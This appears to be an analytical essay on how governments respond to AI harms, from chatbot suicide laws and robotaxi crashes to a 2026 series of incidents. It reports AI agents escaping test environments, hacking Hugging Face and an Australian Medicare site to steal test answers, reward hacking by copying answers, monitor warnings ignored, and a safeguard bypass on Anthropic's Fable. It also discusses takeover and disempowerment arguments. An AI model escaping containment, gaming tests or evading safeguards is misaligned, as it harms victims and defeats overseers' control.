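States began regulating chatbots much sooner than we'd expect if AI harm were simply following the pattern of road deaths or opioids, with decades of very little law. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In May 2025, New York passed a law on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. Garcia testified for a similar bill in California, which became law on October 13, 2025, less than twenty months after Setzer's death and about three years after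 Character.AI opened to the public.

The California law, SB 243, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

OpenAI moved faster than the legislators. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued the company over his death. That day, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. A week later it announced a 120-day plan to send some distressed users to a more careful model and strengthen protections for teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Yet Chakarian found the alerts failing a year later.

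Deepfakes had a similar history. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Texas spread fake nude pictures of her in October 2023. She campaigned for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. President Trump signed it in May 2025.

This is strong evidence against the simple form of premise 2, that governments regulate dispersed harm late. It also gives new support to the idea that identified victims matter, which the donation experiments could no longer support. But the chatbot laws cover little beyond the kinds of cases that prompted them. Legislators removed two provisions from an earlier version of SB 243. One would have addressed the slow harm of growing attachment by banning reward schemes that encourage people to keep chatting. The other would have made companies report how often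 their chatbots were the first to bring up suicide, a number that researchers badly need. Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots on the day he signed SB 243.

General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, lost far more over one injury. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived. Twenty-two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors gave up on robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion.

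Cruise might have kept its permits despite the injury if it had been more honest about the accident. The DMV accused the company of misrepresenting what happened. Officials said they had not seen the part of the video in which the car dragged the injured woman. Cruise disputed this, but it later admitted to giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging.

Two years later an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, to imagine that robotaxis had lowered the overall death rate but that a Waymo car was directly involved in a fatal crash. Asked whether society would accept a death caused by a robot, she said, "I think that society will," according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*, which quotes a report by SFGATE. Headlines made this sound callous, but she also said that companies should have to meet a high standard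 of safety, and that Waymo plans for "when" such a crash happens, not "whether". Semafor took the opposite view, that Waymo could be shut down if it were responsible for a single death.

The evidence doesn't settle which of them is right. Uber stopped testing for nine months after one of its self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, and later sold its self-driving business, but it had no safety record like Waymo's. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. That accident began much like Cruise's, but it is a poor test of what people would accept from a self-driving car at fault, because another car hit the man first.

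Regulators don't seem willing to excuse a specific fault because a company's average safety record is good. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, the California DMV ordered the company off the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" after more encounters with construction zones (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). The DMV could do this at once because robotaxi companies need its permission to operate, whereas chatbot companies and employers that stop hiring graduates need no such permit.

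## The AI break-ins of 2026 and what governments did about them

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computers. Few governments then had the kind of power over AI developers that California has over robotaxi companies. Nobody reported a death from the break-ins, but the American and Australian governments still responded, and the American government took some of its firmest steps before the public knew about any of the break-ins.

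### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a model called Mythos. According to *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026), it could find thousands of weaknesses in the software the internet depends on. Mythos had not yet attacked anyone, but people were alarmed by what such a model could do.

The Trump administration took office wanting to dismantle existing AI regulation. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, write that its position began to shift markedly after Mythos. The heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA voiced grave concerns, and financial regulators worried about attacks on banks.

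Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. President Trump was due to sign a broad executive order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on June 2 asks but does not require companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for 30 days before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

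The order did bind the government. Agencies had to strengthen their defences and design the voluntary scheme by August 1, and the Attorney General had to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026).

Mythos very probably caused this order. The order deals mainly with hacking, which is what had frightened officials, and the administration issued it within two months of the model's debut, after moving the other way until then. But if the reports about the phone calls are right, a few people with access to the president had a lot of influence over how strong the order would be.

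Ten days later, on June 12, the administration took a much firmer step. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, DW reports. Fable was the version for the general public and had extra safeguards, but Amazon had found a way around the ones against hacking. Anthropic ended up disabling both models for everyone.

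These export controls were binding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew them on June 30, writing that "a license is no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help build a common scale for grading such failures.

The government shut down two leading products for 18 days over a weakness that a company had found and reported, which is close to a near miss. It could act quickly because it already had the power to control exports, much as the EPA already had the Clean Air Act when evidence on fine particles emerged.

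The government also asked OpenAI to delay the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company's account in Kahn and Forlini. OpenAI first limited the model to vetted partners, then released it widely on July 9. This was only a request, but OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best products and might not have felt free to refuse.

### What happened and who disclosed it

On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

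OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The models got out of the test environment and onto the internet, identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers, and stole them. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before the two companies spoke.

On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report with more details. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had also missed several warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents going online without permission.

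OpenAI's warnings only had to reach people within the same company, whereas the United Airlines crew that nearly hit a mountain in 1974 had no way to warn other airlines. On July 19, after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's agents broke into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, models had earned rewards by exploiting flaws in the training environment, for example by copying an answer they were supposed to work out.

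In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. News that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies came in September, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) lists that story among its related coverage.

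The break-in that caused OpenAI the most trouble abroad happened before the one at Hugging Face but became public two months after it. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In one way this case is more worrying than the Hugging Face one, because OpenAI had not asked this agent to hack anything.

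Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages released to parliament:

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the Medicare website | June 19 | |
| OpenAI has recorded the break-in, after reviewing old test and training runs | August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | September 10 | 29 |
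| The prime minister's office learns of it | September 19 | 9 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the next day. Most of the three months passed before OpenAI had recorded the break-in. OpenAI then took just over four weeks to report it, and the Australian government was responsible for nine days of the delay.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. But the agent did get some data that wasn't public. In all, OpenAI's agents had entered at least four Australian government websites.

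### What followed in the United States

The disclosure about Hugging Face led to calls for new law within a day. In a social media post, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, demanded mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. The more developed proposals predated the news, though the break-in may have helped them along. A bipartisan draft of a federal AI law, which would have temporarily overridden some state laws, was already out in early June, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The White House was also already reviewing a plan for the industry to police itself through a standards body like the one for American stockbrokers.

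In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face case, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents. A subpoena legally requires a company to hand over information, but it doesn't limit how the company trains or tests its models.

OpenAI restrained itself more than that. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that on July 20, the day before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI had described pausing an unreleased model that escaped from a test environment and posted material on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In late August, OpenAI was still pausing some work on its models, and it had delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. These incidents clearly caused the pauses, but OpenAI paused voluntarily and could decide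 to resume, so an outsider couldn't rely on it to pause next time.

### What followed in Australia

Australia announced the most ambitious legal response. Its government was already preparing an AI law when the Medicare case became public, so we can compare its plans before and after.

| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would enforce safety | Every relevant agency, using existing laws with some new powers | A dedicated AI safety regulator |
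| Main subjects | Copyright, data centres, a duty of care towards users, privacy, safety at work | Security of the most advanced models, added to the earlier plans |
| Reporting of incidents | Not a prominent part of the plan | Companies must quickly notify the government |
| Timing | Law to reach parliament in 2027 | Law to reach parliament in 2027 |

The July column comes from several announcements. On July 10 Andrew Charlton, speaking for the government, said it would pursue AI safety "through every relevant agency and regulator", a position that the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) criticised. Five days later Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory standards, emphasising copyright, according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*. *Meeting of National Cabinet* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) deals mostly with the energy, water and land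 that data centres use. The Attorney-General's Department lists the duty of care, privacy and workplace safety among the government's priorities.

On November 10 Albanese announced the regulator. Companies would have to keep their models secure throughout development, let independent experts check them, and report incidents such as "misaligned behaviour", in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The government had also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare case, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One suggestion was to make it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model it had developed.

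None of this is binding yet. The government hasn't set the fines and has only agreed to consider changing the criminal law. It is also unclear whether the break-in was illegal, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

ABC News and White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* both describe the regulator as a response to the Medicare case. The comparison with July suggests that they are right about the regulator but that the law was coming anyway. The elixir deaths had a similar effect on the American drug bill of 1938.

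Even the additions may not be due entirely to the Medicare case, because other events after the July plans might have led any government to rewrite them. OpenAI made its disclosure about Hugging Face, and the other companies made their admissions. Then in October the Australian government had to take down several websites for urgent repairs, after researchers used AI to find serious flaws in a common programming language.

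The main responses differ both in their force and in how closely they followed from an incident:

| Response | Binding on companies? | Did an incident cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2 | No | Mythos probably did, but Mythos wasn't a break-in |
| US export controls, June 12 to 30 | Yes | Yes, the flaw in Fable's safeguards |
| OpenAI's pauses, July and August | No, the company's own choice | Yes |
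| Draft federal AI law, June | No | It came before the break-ins were public |
| Alabama subpoena, August | Yes, but only for information | Yes, the Hugging Face case |
| Australian regulator and security rules, November | Not until parliament passes them | Partly, since a law was already planned |

### Was Hugging Face a warning shot?

A **warning shot** is an AI incident, short of catastrophe, that makes a larger danger credible. Peter Wallich, who used to work at the British government's AI Security Institute, called the Hugging Face break-in "a clear warning shot" and said until recently people had often dismissed the danger as science fiction.

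An incident can be a warning without anyone acting on it. One checklist has eight conditions for predicting whether a warning will lead governments to restrain the development of AI far more intelligent than humans, in time to prevent it from killing everyone.

| Condition | What it requires | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible enough to expect | Pass, since it happened |
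| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Uncertain |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people | Fail with the public, perhaps a pass with officials |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Pass |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need to change their minds | Uncertain |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Pass |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Uncertain |
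| Response available | Someone has a workable policy ready | Pass for testing and reporting rules, uncertain for anything stricter |

Some of these grades are easy to assign. OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, so nobody had to argue about attribution as they did over smog or opioids. The grade for timeliness is harder because it depends on how soon one expects uncontrollable AI. There is plenty of time to learn from the Hugging Face incident if that is twenty years away, but the incident may have come too late if it is next year.

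The grade for viscerality depends on whose reaction counts. Americans queued for petrol after criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline company in 2021, but Hugging Face lost some code and the answers to a test, and most people had no reason to notice. Yet Connor Leahy, who works for a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, said that people he had spoken to in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". The grade for surprise also depends on whose reaction counts. Wallich's colleagues had expected something like this for years, while the people who called it science fiction presumably hadn't.

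Backlash is the hardest to grade, because the same event can persuade people to build more AI. OpenAI argued that defenders need models that are good at hacking so they can find weaknesses first. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that the leading American models had refused to help analyse the attack because the work looked too much like an attack. His company used a Chinese model instead. He wanted open models without such restrictions, but Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, expected governments to restrict open models with advanced hacking abilities. A government that responds to the warning by spending more on AI for defence hasn't restrained AI development.

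The total also depends on how one combines the grades. If every condition is essential, the whole case fails on viscerality alone. A more generous scorer might give viscerality and each of the three uncertain conditions an even chance, and pass the rest. If those four were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 1 in 16. They aren't independent, since an incident that frightens people is also more likely to turn them against AI, so the chance would be somewhat higher.

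The checklist looks too strict for more modest responses. Mythos led to an executive order even though it was barely visceral as an event, since it hadn't hurt anyone or broken in anywhere. In Australia, having a response available seems to have mattered more than the other conditions, because the government had already promised a law and could add to it.

### No deaths, but a reaction

In the argument about AI, governments supposedly respond to disasters but neglect dispersed harm. The break-ins don't fit either category well, because they were sudden and had a known cause, but nobody died.

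Signal value, the extent to which people see an accident as a sign that worse ones may follow, explains the reaction better than the death toll does. Albanese said that the Medicare case was "minor in terms of direct implications" but that similar incidents elsewhere might be more serious. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for AI companies, said that more powerful agents were coming soon and that the Hugging Face break-in was clear evidence that society didn't know how to make them fully safe. Three Mile Island is the obvious precedent, and some AI security experts had said before the Hugging Face case that governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI".

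On this view, the size of the response should depend on what an incident reveals, and the record partly supports this. The Australians learned from the Medicare case that an ordinary research task could end in a break-in. But signal value can't be the whole explanation, because the Hugging Face case revealed at least as much about AI. The victim in the Medicare case was a government with the power to make laws, and it may have reacted strongly because someone had broken into its own website and told it three months late.

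The less hopeful reading is that break-ins are becoming routine. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face case, it called the incident unprecedented but said it expected such incidents to become more common. By the end of September, three other leading companies had reported their own cases, each less surprising than the last.

A calculation shows how quickly the news value can run out. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI companies' containment is generally weak, and that a break-in is ten times as likely if it is weak as if it is sound. After one break-in she should put the chance at about 53 percent, after two at 92 percent and after three at 99 percent. The first two each move her by about 40 percentage points, the third by 7 and the fourth by less than 1. (This treats the break-ins as independent, which those from a single company are not.)

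By the fourth break-in, there is little left to learn about containment but much better reason to act than after the first. If governments respond to news rather than to the known level of harm, their interest may fade just as the case for rules becomes strongest. Break-ins would then become like road deaths, a steady toll that people know about but no longer find remarkable.

So far there is more evidence against this than for it. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that global unease grew after the string of hacking incidents, and the Australian announcement came only after most of them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, doubted that the Hugging Face incident would lead to regulation on its own, but thought it counted for more because it came so soon after Mythos. Simon MacDougall of the data company ZoomInfo had told a conference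 in June that the biggest event doesn't always drive new regulation, and that it matters how shocks combine.

Officials could be learning less from each break-in while the political pressure from all of them adds up. A fairer test of the reading that break-ins are becoming routine would compare similar victims, such as the first and tenth private companies that an AI agent hacked. The Medicare case can't serve as that test because the victim was a government.

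## Arguments about which pattern AI harm will follow

The break-ins killed nobody, and most dispersed harm from AI remains unmeasured, so the record so far is a poor guide to the harm AI will do once it is more capable and more common. Some researchers expect that harm to stay dispersed. Others expect a single visible disaster, a catastrophe that comes with no useful warning, or a build-up of small harms that ends in the collapse of society.

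### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for dispersed harm is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise is that new technology spreads slowly. Someone has to invent a method, someone else has to turn it into a product, and then people have to change how they work. Electric power did little for productivity in the 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old. Narayanan and Kapoor expect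 even slower change where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main premise is that people will stay in control. Organisations usually give a system more responsibility only after it has done well with less. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. They therefore call a catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty.

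If both premises are right, the harms that matter most are job losses, inequality, entrenched discrimination, surveillance and the erosion of trust. Few of these have a specific date or a single culprit. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect all AI harm to be like this. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars. When a car fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. They expect other uses to resemble social media, where researchers still disagree about the effects on users.

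The events of 2026 fit this view poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the risk comes from how people use AI, and much less from how companies develop it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and no organisation had decided to trust them with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the break-ins did little damage and that OpenAI paused some of its work afterwards, which is roughly the shutdown and redesign they would predict.

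Slow adoption also offers little protection against criminals. A hospital may spend years checking an AI system before using it, but a gang can use AI to attack the hospital without anyone's approval. The essay leaves out military AI, though its authors agree it is a concern.

The philosopher Gus Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, also expects slow harm, but his reason is that AI is unreliable. If a model completes a task 80 percent of the time, it has a 99.8 percent chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, but only a 41 percent chance of succeeding all four times. On real tax work, the best models were right on a single attempt 78 percent of the time, but right five times in a row only 29 percent of the time. An AI that tried to seize power would have to carry out a long plan against opposition without a serious mistake, and Skorburg thinks today's models are nowhere near reliable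 enough.

He worries more that organisations will rebuild human work around AI to make it reliable. Suppose a benefits office lets an AI system decide claims for ten years. By then the office may employ nobody who knows how to decide one, which would make it hard to go back even if the system treats people badly. Each step towards this is small and probably saves money.

Unreliability protects people less when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose an AI completes each step of a ten-step attack 80 percent of the time. It will finish the attack about 11 percent of the time, but if it tries 20 companies, it has about a 90 percent chance of getting into at least one. Unreliable AI can therefore still do sudden damage. This is less of a problem for Skorburg's view of takeover, because a failed attempt to seize power would alert everyone. He thinks a catastrophe that people could recover from is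 likely, perhaps from AI-assisted hacking or from unreliable agents in weapons and infrastructure.

### Small harms that end in collapse

Dispersed harm could also cause a disaster by weakening the institutions that would otherwise contain it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The **decisive hypothesis** is that this happens in one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI taking control. The **accumulative hypothesis** is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

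She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody believes official announcements. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

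The trigger in this story is a problem because losing power on three continents would be a terrible disaster even in a rich society with honest news and full employment. The story would support the accumulative hypothesis only if it showed that a healthy society could survive the same blackout, and that the earlier damage made the difference. Otherwise it mostly describes a sudden disaster.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weaker evidence that they lead to collapse, because supply chains and economies largely recovered. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that governments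 should build the monitoring systems to do it, which is sensible advice but doesn't make the hypothesis easier to test now.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) breaks a similar argument into three claims: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will make one another much worse, and that the combined harm will be large enough to count as a catastrophe. Separating the claims makes it easier to see where the argument could fail. It depends most on the second claim. Suppose a power cut alone would kill 100 people, and a week of fake emergency messages alone would kill 10. If the messages arrived during the power cut and sent patients to hospitals without electricity, the two together might kill 500 people instead of 110.

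But interactions can also reduce harm. AI that finds and repairs weaknesses in software could prevent the power cut, and the fake messages would then do much less damage. Bales deliberately leaves such benefits out, because he wants only to show that the bad outcome is plausible enough to study. His argument doesn't establish whether the harmful interactions will outweigh the helpful ones.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence without any triggering event, through a series of legal and even popular decisions. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. A government funded by income tax, for example, has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content. That reason would weaken if AI did nearly all the work and a few AI companies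 paid nearly all the tax. Companies and governments that kept relying on people would also tend to lose to competitors that didn't.

One objection to the idea of gradual disempowerment is that people can keep power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. The comparison is imperfect, since pensioners live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves, but it shows that gradual disempowerment requires voting and property rights to weaken too, which is harder to predict than the loss of jobs.

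### A Hindenburg for AI

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, thinks AI could suffer a disaster like that of the *Hindenburg*, the German airship that caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people. The airship was "a dead technology from that point on", he said, as Landymore reports in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*. He made the case in a public lecture in February 2026, the Royal Society's *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026). According to RNZ (2026), he blames commercial pressure, which leads companies to rush out products before they understand the flaws.

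Such a disaster could come about in at least two ways, one of which is misuse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity predicted that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people would rise substantially if language models reached certain levels of skill. Only one group would need to succeed to cause such an epidemic, even if everyone else used the same models harmlessly.

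A sudden disaster can also happen when one model fails in many places at once, even if it is as reliable as the separate programs it replaces. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals checks prescriptions with its own software, and each program fails on one day in 1,000. On an average day, one hospital has a problem, and it can call its neighbours for help. If all 1,000 hospitals instead use the same AI model, which also fails on one day in 1,000, the average number of failures is the same. But the failures now all happen on the same day, about once every three years, and no hospital can turn to a neighbour for help.

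Ordinary software has already caused a sudden, widespread failure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. Bales points out that AI could make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still cause bigger accidents, if complex systems come to depend on it.

*The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares*, from flyingpenguin, objects that Wooldridge treats disaster as a future event when AI is already doing constant damage that gets no attention. That may be true, but it doesn't make a large accident less likely.

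A bigger weakness in the comparison with airships is that their passengers soon had aeroplanes. When the *Titanic* sank in 1912, people who wanted to cross the Atlantic had no alternative to ships, so they kept using them, and governments agreed on new rules for lifeboats and radio. Companies that have rebuilt their work around AI would be more like the passengers of 1912. Even if the disaster Wooldridge predicts does happen, he could be wrong that it would end the use of AI.

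### Catastrophe without a useful warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the greatest danger will give no usable warning. In *The Problem*, an introduction that both men helped write, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human ability. They think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every field, will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. They conclude that building it would be lethal, but think sufficiently aggressive policy can still prevent this.

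In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect no clear alarm. They argue that an AI that could defeat humanity would be smart enough not to make a clumsy attempt first. They also argue that danger needn't grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as an animal a tenth of the way to being human didn't travel a tenth of the way to the moon.

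Any disaster that people survive would therefore come from a weaker AI, and they might learn the wrong lesson from it. Suppose a terrorist tricks a chatbot into helping with a biological weapon. AI companies could say that the chatbot was too stupid to notice the trick, so the solution is smarter AI. People would also get used to AIs trying to escape, because each attempt would be only slightly more competent than the last.

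Yudkowsky and Soares use Covid-19 to show how badly people respond even to a huge shock. Scientists still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. The possibility that it did was not enough to make governments ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though few researchers do them. In *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether the policy response would be insufficient in that case. Its 22 forecasters put the chance of an insufficient response at 69 percent.

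Some people inside the leading companies also take extinction seriously. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Franzen is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

Kaveh (2026), a physicist, accepts in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that AI could become better than the best humans and have goals nobody wanted. But he thinks stories of extinction overlook how hard it would be for an AI to assemble factories, materials and transport on the vast scale needed to replace humanity. Moving all that takes a long time, and people would notice the preparations. This is a good objection to extinction within a few years, but it is less convincing over several decades if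 people spend that time building automated factories for their own reasons.

The claim about warnings is easier to compare with events. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that people had met the existing signs with something like a collective shrug. The American and Australian governments responded more strongly in 2026. Gowers (2026), a leading mathematician, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that the subject "suddenly became a hot topic" that autumn. But even an interested person can overlook much of what a warning contains. Gowers was already drafting an essay on extinction risk, yet he admits that he hadn't at first read anything detailed about the Hugging Face case and so had missed its more disturbing aspects.

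The break-ins also give some support to people who expect warnings. The agents were capable enough to do damage but clumsy enough for Hugging Face to catch them, and that combination makes an incident useful as a warning. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), reviewing the year since the book, stress how much of the story came out only later. They could add that these AIs were far from superintelligent, so their clumsiness is little evidence of what a superintelligence would do. That reply may be correct, but it means neither quiet years nor minor disasters count much against their position.

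### Why counting incidents can't settle the argument

A simple model shows why recording AI incidents for a few years and checking whether most of the damage comes from small ones or large ones can fail to settle the argument.

Suppose damage from incidents follows a **power law**, so that the chance of an incident doing more than x units of damage is x^−α, where one unit is the damage done by the smallest incident that counts. The higher α is, the rarer large incidents are. If α is 2, 1 incident in 100 does more than 10 units of damage, and 1 in 10,000 does more than 100. If α is 0.5, almost 1 in 3 does more than 10 units, and 1 in 10 does more than 100.

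When α is above 1, incidents have a finite average size. Total damage grows in proportion to the number of incidents, n, while the largest incident grows only about as fast as n^(1/α), so its share of the total shrinks towards zero. With α at 2 and 10,000 incidents, the total is about 20,000 units and the largest incident is typically between 100 and 200 units, less than 1 percent of the total.

When α is below 1, the average never settles down, because sooner or later an incident comes along that outweighs most of what came before. The expected ratio of the total to the largest incident then tends to 1/(1 − α):

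| α | Total damage divided by the largest incident |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

The formula follows from comparing the smaller incidents with the largest, which does m units of damage. On average, each smaller incident does about α/(1 − α) × m^−α times as much damage as the largest. There are roughly n of them, so together they do about α/(1 − α) × n × m^−α times as much. The factor n × m^−α is the number of incidents we'd expect to exceed m, and it averages 1 when m is the largest of n incidents. The smaller incidents therefore add α/(1 − α) times the largest, and adding 1 for the largest itself gives 1/(1 − α).

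At α = 0.5, the largest event does about as much damage as all the others combined, even if there are thousands of others. Anyone who looked at the record before it happened would have missed about half the damage. If the number of incidents doubles, there is an even chance that the new half contains the largest so far, whatever α is. The chance that the new half contains an incident at least ten times larger than any before it is 1 percent at α = 2 and 24 percent at α = 0.5.

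Estimates of α from past incidents are too rough when there are few incidents, because the standard error is about α divided by the square root of their number. If the true value is 1 and we have 50 incidents, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3. At 0.7 the largest incident would account for about a third of all the damage, while at 1.3 its share would shrink toward zero as incidents accumulated.

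Records of cyberattacks don't resolve this either. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette measured data breaches by the number of people whose personal details were exposed, and found α to be about 0.7. In *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest found that a log-normal curve fit the sizes of American breaches. That curve also allows for very large breaches, but they eventually become so rare that the largest one's share of the total shrinks toward zero as breaches accumulate. The two curves can look alike over the range of the data and differ greatly beyond it. Stolen records are also a poor measure of harm, since a breach that exposes a hundred million email addresses may hurt people less than an attack that shuts down one hospital.

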